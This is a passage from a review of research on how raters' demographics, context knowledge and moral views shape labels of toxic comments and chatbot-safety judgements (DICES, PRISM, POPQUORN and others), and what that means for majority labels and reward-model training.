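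Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 20 comments from a set of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each comment. The researchers chose many comments that people tend to disagree about. All five raters gave the same answer on only 15 percent of the comments. Even when all five agreed that a comment was toxic, they almost never chose the same reasons from a list that included insults, threats and profanity.

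Kumar and colleagues counted any rating of at least "moderately toxic" as a toxic label, and estimated the effect of each rater trait with the others held constant. The odds of labeling a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for raters who called religion very important as for those who called it unimportant. If a rater who considers religion unimportant would label 20 percent of comments toxic, an otherwise similar rater who considers it very important would label about 32 percent toxic. The odds ratio was 1.64 for LGBTQ raters, 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic comments, and 1.13 for members of racial or ethnic minorities, each compared with other raters. Conservatives did not differ significantly from liberals.

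*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) is a smaller study with a more representative sample. Its dataset, POPQUORN, covers four labelling tasks, and the participants were recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. With the comment held constant, Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave scores about 0.31 points higher than those under 25. Scores did not differ significantly by sex or level of education.

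A sample that matches the population contains few members of each minority. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), which reuses POPQUORN's ratings, counts 65 non-white raters and 197 white raters for this task. The estimate for Black raters comes from only some of those 65. Pei and Jurgens's statistical model has a term for the comment but none for the rater, so it treats each person's roughly 50 ratings as independent evidence, which makes group differences look more certain than they are.

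The small numbers also affect Pei and Jurgens's comparison of their ratings with offensiveness scores the comments already had from an earlier project. White raters' averages correlated at 0.66 with those scores, and Black and Asian raters' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably white. But each comment had six or seven ratings from white raters and about two from everyone else combined. Averages over fewer ratings are noisier, so the minority groups' correlations would have been lower even if all groups had judged alike.

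The American studies disagree about which groups are stricter:

| Trait | *Annotators with Attitudes*, 15 posts | Kumar and colleagues | Pei and Jurgens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black raters slightly higher on anti-Black posts only | Minorities slightly higher | Black raters higher than white |
| Gender | Women higher on anti-Black posts | No difference | No difference between men and women |
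| Age | Not analysed | Under 35 higher than 35 to 44 | 60 and over higher than under 25 |
| Politics | Conservatives lower on anti-Black posts, higher on swearing | Conservatives and liberals alike | Not analysed |

The two results on politics may be compatible. If conservatives are more lenient about racist posts and stricter about swearing, the effects could cancel out in a large mixture of comments. The wording of the question may explain other differences. In a pilot survey, Kumar and colleagues found that people understood "toxic" more broadly than "offensive" and were more likely to apply it to off-topic or unconstructive comments.

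### Raters in 21 countries

The American studies cannot show how raters in Manila or Lagos would label the same comments. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions, all of whom reported that they read and wrote English well. Each rated up to 40 items from a set of 4,554 English comments that Jigsaw had collected earlier, and every comment received at least three ratings from each region.

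A few months earlier, the same researchers had published an analysis of these raters, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). Average offensiveness ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and an East Asian group that also included Singapore and Vietnam (both 0.80). The gap between the top and bottom regions was about a third of the typical spread of individual ratings, and it remained after accounting for age, gender or social status. Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

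Chinese raters had by far the lowest average, below 0.6. More than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an age profile unlike any other country's. The researchers repeated the regional analysis without China and reached the same conclusions. They also found that individuals within a country differed far more than countries or regions did.

After rating, participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 36 statements that measure how much a person cares about each of six moral concerns: care for others, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Only care and purity accounted for a significant but small part of the regional differences in offensiveness ratings. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points higher for offensiveness. For purity, the figure was 0.05.

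Some of this could come from how people use rating scales. Anyone who tends to choose high numbers will agree more with moral statements and rate comments as more offensive. POPQUORN has a similar ambiguity, because Black raters gave higher scores for offensiveness in one task and for politeness in another. But a habit of choosing high numbers should link offensiveness to all six moral concerns, and only two of them accounted for the regional gaps.

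Majorities in different regions sometimes gave the same comment opposite labels. One comment asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called it offensive, while those in Oceania, East Asia, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. The split does not simply separate religious regions from secular ones. A majority may also have been only two people out of three. On average, regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups and least about those that a program had selected for their moral language.

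### Thresholds, context and moral views

When two groups label the same text differently, they may have different thresholds for calling it toxic or offensive, know different things about the context, or hold different moral views. These causes have different consequences for a language model trained on the groups' judgements.

Raters with different thresholds agree about which comments are worse but not about where "toxic" begins, so the stricter raters would give higher toxicity ratings to nearly everything. This greatly affects single labels, because a stricter pool labels more comments toxic. It may not affect comparisons between two answers at all, since a stricter rater who finds both a little worse still prefers the same one, and a reward model learns only from the difference between them.

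Raters with different context can understand the same comment differently. In the example about the terrorist, raters who recognize the sarcasm and raters who miss it are judging different messages. If context explains all of the disagreement, telling every rater what the writer meant should make the labels converge. However, raters with different moral views can agree on what a comment means and still disagree about whether it is wrong. One rater may think it is fair to mock a double standard about race, while another thinks nobody should joke about skin colour.

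Kumar and colleagues, like Pei and Jurgens, estimated one average shift for each group across all comments, which can't separate a general difference in strictness from stronger reactions to particular kinds of text. *Annotators with Attitudes* comes closer to separating them because it analyzed different types of posts separately. Raters with racist beliefs were more lenient about anti-Black posts and, if anything, harsher about posts in African American English. A general difference in strictness can't explain both results, although the second was weak. The opposite splits in Goyal and colleagues' examples also suggest that groups differ in more than strictness, but the researchers selected those examples from the extremes.

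Kumar and colleagues also tested something close to the threshold explanation. They used Perspective's scores to predict which comments a person would not want to see. A single cut-off for everyone was right 37 percent of the time, separate cut-offs for demographic groups at most 44 percent, and a cut-off fitted to each person 68 percent. Thresholds therefore seem to vary mainly between individuals. The remaining wrong predictions could come from differences in context or moral views, or from errors in Perspective's scores.

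The main evidence for the context explanation is the dialect experiment, in which information about the author changed raters' labels. In the same experiment, raters said much more often that a text might offend others than that it offended them, which suggests they can separate the two judgments. But the researchers did not compare how Black and white raters responded to the information, so the experiment cannot establish that missing context causes the differences between those groups.

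The strongest correlations support the moral explanation, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Someone who believes that discrimination has ended may understand a post demanding a white history month and find the demand fair, but may also fail to recognize it as a familiar argument against Black Americans. The Modern Racism Scale mixes claims about facts, such as whether discrimination persists, with judgements about what minorities deserve. To separate knowledge of context from moral views, researchers could explain each post to a random half of the raters in every group, then ask all raters what the writer meant and whether it was acceptable to say, but none of these studies did so.

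## Group differences in ratings of chatbot answers

Groups of raters disagree about toxic comments, but this is relevant to chatbots only if similar disagreements appear when people rate a chatbot's answers. Two public datasets can be used to check this. DICES contains judgements of whether a chatbot's reply was safe, and PRISM contains scores that people gave to answers in conversations they had started themselves.

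### The design of DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew the conversations in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) from about 8,000 that Google had collected for LaMDA, in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply.

In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 57 women and 47 men; 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. In the other part, DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States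 each judged some of the 990 conversations, and every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

Most datasets of this kind have three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups on a single conversation and often too few to settle its label. If 40 percent of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would still label it unsafe about 32 percent of the time. With 104 raters, the chance falls below 2 percent. Every rater in DICES-350 also rated every conversation, so no group can look stricter merely because it received worse conversations, a common problem in group comparisons.

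The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about each reply. Eight were about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation, and two about a policy on polarizing topics and endorsements. DICES-990 used 24 questions. A rater's overall judgement is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" only if every answer is "no". In DICES-350, just over 60 percent of the overall judgements were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

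This rule can turn a small difference in caution into a large difference in overall judgements. If a rater had an independent 2.5 percent chance of answering "yes" to each of the 16 questions, 33 percent of the overall judgements would be "unsafe". With a 3.5 percent chance, 43 percent would be. Real answers are not independent, because a reply that seems hateful often seems harmful too, so the true effect is probably smaller.

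The rule also merges different objections. In the case of the woman who asks a chatbot about clinics in Switzerland for her dying father, one rater might say "yes" because the information could lead to a death, and another because the chatbot engaged with a controversial topic, which the question on political affiliation covers. Both judgements become "unsafe". The dataset keeps the separate answers, but most of the follow-up analysis uses the overall judgement.

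Many attempts to provoke the chatbot produced nothing alarming. Google's experts rated more than 40 percent of the DICES-350 conversations as benign, and most of those were banter. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces a mild example from DICES-990. Someone says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

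DICES records the raters' country, gender, race or ethnicity, age and education, but not their politics or religion. Researchers therefore cannot use it to test whether beliefs predict safety ratings better than race does, a pattern Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts. The ratings are still used in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark from October 2026 that draws 167 test items from each part of DICES.

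### Experts and the crowd

An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each DICES-350 conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. This gold label differs from the crowd's majority vote in 34 percent of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30 percent of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent.

Majority voting probably accounts for some of the gap. If 45 of the 104 raters call a reply unsafe, the crowd's label is still "safe", even though those 45 agree with an expert who says "unsafe". The 34 percent figure is also specific to this sample, because Aroyo and colleagues deliberately balanced conversations labelled safe with conversations labelled unsafe. Experts and the public would presumably agree more often in ordinary chatbot use, where most replies are harmless.

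The experts also oversee safety evaluations and write the guidelines that raters follow, so they know the policies well. They may recognize a violation in a reply that praises a brand or takes a side in a political dispute, while a layperson may see no danger in it. If so, the gold label is a better guide to whether a reply complies with company policy than to whether the public would object to it.

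A developer who treats the gold label as correct would conclude that the crowd missed many unsafe replies, and might then screen out raters who say "safe" too often. If some groups say "safe" more often than others, this screening would unintentionally change the make-up of the rater pool.

Experts sometimes disagree too. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians rated chatbot replies in conversations about adolescents' mental health. To settle on workable standards, they calibrated their ratings in two rounds, first on 10 conversations and then on 20. This brought their ratings closer together, but disagreements persisted, and the group agreed that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

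### Agreement within and between groups

If a group has its own view of safety, its members should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this idea into a measure and applied it to the 104 raters of DICES-350:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that group members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. They agree more with each other when the index is above 1, and more with outsiders when it is below 1.

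The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If raters labeled conversations at random, calling two thirds safe and one third unsafe, two raters would disagree 44 percent of the time. If they actually disagreed 36 percent of the time, alpha would be 0.19. For groups defined by age, gender or race alone, alpha ranged from 0.145 to 0.215, so raters in the same group agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

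To test the results, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic profiles while leaving the ratings in place. They counted how often a shuffled group scored as extremely as the real one.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
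| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |

Age and gender had no significant effect on their own. Six of the 20 groups tested had an index that was significant at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce about one. Only the index for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people.

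White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute white men's high agreement with one another to this preference, although alpha, the measure of agreement, is meant to discount agreement that arises only because one answer is more common.

Asian women agreed with each other less than they agreed with raters outside their group. A developer who added nine of them to a rater pool would get a mix of opinions rather than a shared view. The researchers suggest that such groups contain subgroups whose members have more in common with outsiders.

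How groups vote determines whether a pool's make-up changes its final labels, and voting partly cancels out individual quirks. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also compared each group's most popular answer with that of everyone else. Agreement between men's and women's votes was 0.80, as was agreement between Black raters' votes and everyone else's. For White raters it was only 0.55, and this result remained significant after correction. Majority labels from a mostly White pool, such as Anthropic's in 2022, could therefore differ noticeably from those of a more mixed pool.

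Which traits matter depends on the task. When the researchers applied the index to Davani and colleagues' ratings of offensive comments from 21 countries, both region and age had significant effects. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) studied AI-generated images, using 31,980 responses to 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Raters from 30 demographic groups had an overall agreement of 0.24. It reported that groups differed significantly in the harm they perceived, and that these differences depended on the context.

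### Which groups call more replies unsafe

The GRASP index can miss a group that is stricter than others on average if its members disagree a lot with each other. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) used both parts of DICES to look for differences in strictness.

In their opening example, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. In a pool of only Black and White raters who judged at these rates, the majority would call the reply unsafe as long as White raters made up less than about 59 percent of the pool.

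The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and chance alone would produce a handful of gaps this large among 350 conversations. But this gap has a plausible cause. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, suggests that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to references to lynching.

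To find patterns across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models. In simplified form, the basic model is:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = a + rater + conversation + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ

Here *a* is the baseline. The rater term accounts for a person who is strict about everything, and the conversation term accounts for a reply that nearly everyone dislikes. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a particular group and 0 if not, and its coefficient b is that group's average shift. The table gives odds ratios for race and ethnicity relative to White raters, with gender, age and education held constant. If the model is right, the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying in the interval.

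| Group | Odds ratio for "unsafe" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latino | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |

Despite the lynching example, Black and White raters did not clearly differ on average. The largest difference, for South Asian raters, is mostly a difference between countries, since 92 of the 97 South Asian raters reported in the 2024 paper were in India. The paper's demographic table, however, lists only 46 South Asian raters. Homan and colleagues add that South Asian women may have lacked cultural context for some of the conversations on which they differed most from other raters. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar references rather than a stricter view of what a chatbot may say.

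The researchers mainly emphasize combinations of traits. In a model that lets the effect of gender vary by race, East Asian women's odds of calling a reply unsafe were about half those of White men, while South Asian women's odds were about two and a half times those of White men. These figures apply to graduates who rated the earliest batch of conversations. The evidence that the combination of race and gender matters beyond their separate effects is fairly strong for East Asian women and weaker for South Asian women.

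Homan and colleagues conclude that race affects safety ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. But the table above, from their simpler model, suggests that race also has an effect on its own, since three of the five intervals exclude a ratio of 1. Their conclusion seems to rest on the race terms in the more complex model. Those terms apply only to a reference group, such as men with a degree, so they don't measure the average effect of race. The complex model also predicted ratings about as well as the simple one.

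Younger raters called more replies unsafe than older ones did. One passage in the paper mistakenly states the reverse, but the results table, the figure and the discussion all show this pattern. GRASP found no age effect in DICES-350, but the two findings are compatible because younger raters can be stricter on average without agreeing with each other any more than with older raters. The two studies also used different sets of raters, since GRASP excluded those in India.

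Some of the most striking estimates concern the ten Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of calling a reply unsafe rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points. Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were an estimated 3.1 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, which is consistent with both no effect and a very large one.

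### Conversations that participants chose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, whereas DICES raters judged other people's attempts to provoke a chatbot.

Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and about how a model should behave. The researchers then asked each one to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidelines about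 what makes a good answer, so the scores depend more on participants' own standards than ratings made under a company's instructions do.

The sample is much broader than the early rater pools at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't represent the world. All participants spoke English and joined through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and recruited everyone else through 33 national studies. The pool as a whole still skews White, Western and educated. The survey's standard questions covered religion but not politics.

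In the survey, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided about whether it should reflect their own values, with scores spread widely around an average of 54. These stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers.

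A program sorted 70 percent of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the researchers tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised each topic. After adjusting for conversation type, they found that 11 percent of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1 percent. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

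When raters both write the prompts and judge the answers, their interests determine which questions the reward model learns about. An American pool would supply more comparisons on abortion than a pool from anywhere else, even if both pools preferred the same answers. But different groups often raised the same subjects. In 84 percent of the small clusters of similar messages, the participants were at least as demographically varied as a random sample. One cluster, on whether God exists, had seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question still preferred different answers, so differences in topic do not explain all of the disagreement.

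### Model rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by participants' scores. Their method can be pictured as a walk from model to model, in which a step to a rival is more likely the more often that rival wins direct comparisons. A model's rank score is the share of time the walk spends at that model. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation.

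Some models ranked much higher or lower when the researchers included only participants from one region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Small samples may have caused part of these shifts. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models became almost equal, so their order could easily change from one draw to the next. Participants outside Britain and the United States were spread over many countries, so each region's sample was limited. The largest regional shifts are also the most likely to be partly due to chance, because the researchers chose them from many combinations of model and region.

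People may prefer one model over another for reasons other than its moral opinions. Participants gave lower scores to answers that contained phrases about being an AI without personal opinions, and even lower scores to refusals. They gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question. Together, these features explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores. If people in one region mind refusals more than people in another, a model that refuses often would rank lower in that region even if everyone agreed with its opinions.

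The rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. The open model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in those where raters could choose any subject, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, often on coding and other practical tasks.

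### A sample in the seat of power

Suppose a small group of people chose one model for a whole country. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with the British and American samples, putting different groups "in the seat of power". Each run had three steps:

1. Draw a group of people. Some groups were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample, and others were 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.
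2. Give everyone the model with the highest average rating in that group.
3. Measure how well this model suits the whole population, and also how well it suits people who are not male, not White, or under 45.

The researchers measured satisfaction by the average rating of the chosen model and by how often people preferred it to the other models that answered their opening message. They redrew the group many times to see how much the outcome depended on who was in it.

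Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. A sample of 10 people can easily include several with unusual tastes, which tend to average out in a sample of 100. Random samples of 100 mostly did better than smaller samples or samples from a single group. In the American data, for example, a group of men tended to choose a worse model for the population than a representative group of the same size did.

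People outside the group that chose the model tended to be worse off. The clearest case is the group of 100 White Americans. Its choices appeared to be better for the population as a whole than those of 100 representative Americans, meaning that they were at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction. Yet non-White Americans were worse off under them. This can happen because White people are the majority, so a model that suits them raises the average even if it suits others less. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White group and missed the harm to everyone else.

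The researchers acknowledge that the average ratings also depend on how each person uses the slider. Their measure of how often people preferred a model avoids this problem because it uses only the order of each person's own ratings.

On that measure, no model was the top choice most of the time. The most popular model in the American sample was the top choice 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking at random among the four answers participants usually saw. If participants had compared it with all 20 rivals at once, the figure could only have been lower. Changing who chooses the model changes which people get the one they want, but none of these models would have satisfied most people.

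The groups in the simulation could choose only among 21 finished models, each with its own training data, instructions and style. Training a model on a group's ratings might produce one that suits the group better than any of these, provided the training preserves the group's preferences. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Aroyo and colleagues trained a model on one group's ratings, so their data cannot show whether training preserves those preferences.

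## How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Most studies that have measured how well a rater's age, race, gender and education predict that rater's labels found that these traits have little predictive power. This is the main objection to the idea that a pool's demographics shape a model, since it suggests that swapping one group of raters for another might change very little. But groups can differ on average even if most of the disagreement is within each group. Because developers train on many people's labels combined, a trait that barely helps to predict one person's label can still affect the combined result.

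### The share of variance

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) reanalysed ten sets of ratings that include information about each rater. They split the variance of the ratings (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part due to the text, a part due to the raters' recorded traits, and a remainder. The traits explained 0.5 to 10.6 percent of the variance.

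This total includes differences between texts, which no rater trait could explain. Removing them leaves the disagreement about the same text. For offensiveness in POPQUORN, the text accounts for 29 percent of the variance and rater traits for 2.9 percent, so traits explain 2.9 of the remaining 71 percentage points, or about 4 percent of that disagreement. The last column of the table gives this share for six of the ten datasets.

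| Ratings | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | 2.9% | 4% |
| Politeness, POPQUORN | 1.4% | 3% |
| Toxicity, *Annotators with Attitudes* | 4.5% | 10% |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 14% |
| Acceptability of everyday actions, mostly US raters | 9.7% | 15% |
| Acceptability of everyday actions, volunteers from 87 countries | 0.5% | 1% |

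Even by this more generous measure, traits explain at most 15 percent of the disagreement in any of the ten datasets. The two toxicity datasets in the table also record attitudes, so demographics alone would explain less there. Pei and Jurgens found statistically significant differences by race and age in the same POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, but a difference can be statistically significant and still be small.

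Hu and Collier's regression gives each trait one fixed effect on all texts. It therefore misses differences that change direction from text to text, such as conservatives being stricter about swearing but more lenient about racist posts. It also ignores combinations of traits. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations on ratings from 100 Americans, who each scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance on their own and 6.9 percent when the model included their combinations. Some of that increase may be due to chance, since the larger model fitted 24 predictors to only 100 people.

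### Models that learn the rater, not the group

The ecological fallacy is inferring how a person behaves from the average of their group. Women may rate comments as more offensive than men do on average, but many women will be more lenient than the average man.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing a rater's demographic group helps a model predict that rater's toxicity labels. They used 5,002 of the raters in Kumar and colleagues' dataset. Their baseline was a neural network with a separate final layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained versions with the raters shuffled between groups.

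The baseline network, which had no group layers, scored 62.2 out of 100 for women. The score was 62.3 with group layers and 62.4 when the groups were shuffled. No difference was statistically significant for any trait. But the baseline had already learned from each rater's own labels. If a woman's labels already show that she is strict, her gender may add nothing to the predictions, even if women are stricter on average.

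Predicting the labels of new raters is a fairer test. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,614 American raters and five tasks, including the safety ratings in DICES-350. They trained Meta's Llama 3 on the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

For raters who also appeared in the training data, the four traits improved predictions, but a number identifying each rater improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number brought no further gain. For new raters, the traits barely helped. Most of the traits' gain for raters in the training data came from those whose combination of traits was unique. The model had apparently used the combination to identify individual raters and had learned little about how groups rate.

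Other researchers have had more success with demographics. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted how members of the group that a text targets would rate it. *Beyond Demographics* acknowledges that, in their setting, demographic traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya et al., 2026) offers a more recent possible counterexample. It introduces DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait when predicting who will disagree and about what. On DICES, DiADEM's predictions of disagreement correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.75. Race and age received the largest weights, both on DICES and on a dataset of politically offensive text.

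These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. A model can often predict from the text alone that a joke about lynching will divide raters more than small talk will, so a correlation of 0.75 need not come from demographics. The weights also only compare the traits with each other, so race could have the largest weight even if all the traits together added little to the prediction.

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed findings. They split a hate-speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 random ways, with no raters or comments shared between the two. Demographic traits tended to help more when raters agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. They also helped more when there was more training data and when that data included the test raters' combinations of traits.

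In one favourable split, adding traits raised the classifier's score from 64.7 to 66.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Shuffling the traits between people gave 64.5, so the gain depended on matching traits to the right people. In an unfavourable split, the score was 92.3 with or without traits. Group differences are therefore detectable in this dataset, but they are small and matter mostly for contested comments. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2026) also reports that a demographic model did especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement.

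### How small differences change majority labels

Suppose that members of group A call a post offensive 60 percent of the time and members of group B 40 percent. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the labels from an equal mix of the two groups have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4 percent, of the variance. Someone who guessed each rater's label from their group would be right only 60 percent of the time.

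Now suppose a majority vote decides the label. Five raters from group A would label the post offensive about 68 percent of the time, and five from group B about 32 percent. With 101 raters from a single group, the figures are about 98 percent for A and 2 percent for B. Differences between individuals largely cancel out in a big pool, but the difference between the groups remains. A pool of 81 people from A and 20 from B would label the post offensive about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent for a nearly even mix.

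The result depends on the two groups being on opposite sides of 50 percent. If 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B called the post offensive, group membership would explain slightly more of the variance, about 6 percent, but a majority of 101 raters from either group would almost always call the post offensive. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether changing the rater pool would change the labels.

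The example also assumes that raters judge independently and that the groups differ by 20 percentage points on this post. Traits explain about 4 percent of the same-text disagreement in POPQUORN too, but that figure combines several traits and averages over many comments, so it doesn't mean that any two groups differ by 20 points on a typical comment.

Real votes show something similar. In DICES, raters of the same race agreed only slightly more than chance, but White raters' majority votes still differed noticeably from everyone else's. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that lets users choose a jury whose views should decide whether a comment is toxic. The system predicts how the jurors would rate the comment and combines the predictions. Sixteen participants put together juries, and their choices changed some of the labels a standard classifier would have given. The effect was largest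 for the most divisive comments.

In many preference datasets, a single rater judges each pair of answers, so there is no majority vote. Any averaging across raters must happen when the reward model learns from many similar pairs.

### Inconsistent raters

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings, and this noise makes group differences harder to detect. If a fifth of the ratings in the example were coin flips, the groups would call the post offensive 58 and 42 percent of the time, and group membership would explain 2.6 percent of the variance instead of 4. Some of the disagreement that demographics don't explain may therefore come from inattention rather than differences in moral views.

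In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. They used the PluriHarms ratings and split the raters at the median level of inconsistency. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them gave a harm score above 50.

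Compared with draws from the whole pool, draws from only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and draws from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6 percent figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed 17 labels, or about 11 percent. Those raters were half the pool, not just a few careless people.

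The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured may also reflect the distinctions raters draw between prompts, rather than carelessness. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues had chosen the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who distinguishes between a researcher's question about self-harm and a request for a method may therefore look less consistent than one who scores everything about self-harm as very harmful.

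The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. But if people who object to whole topics score as more consistent, the filter may simply have selected stricter raters. The researchers say it is not yet known whether such filtering improves reward models.

Repeated ratings of the same answer are more direct evidence. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had been confused or inattentive in four. These causes are hard to tell apart,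 since someone who doesn't care about a greeting may also not pay attention to it.

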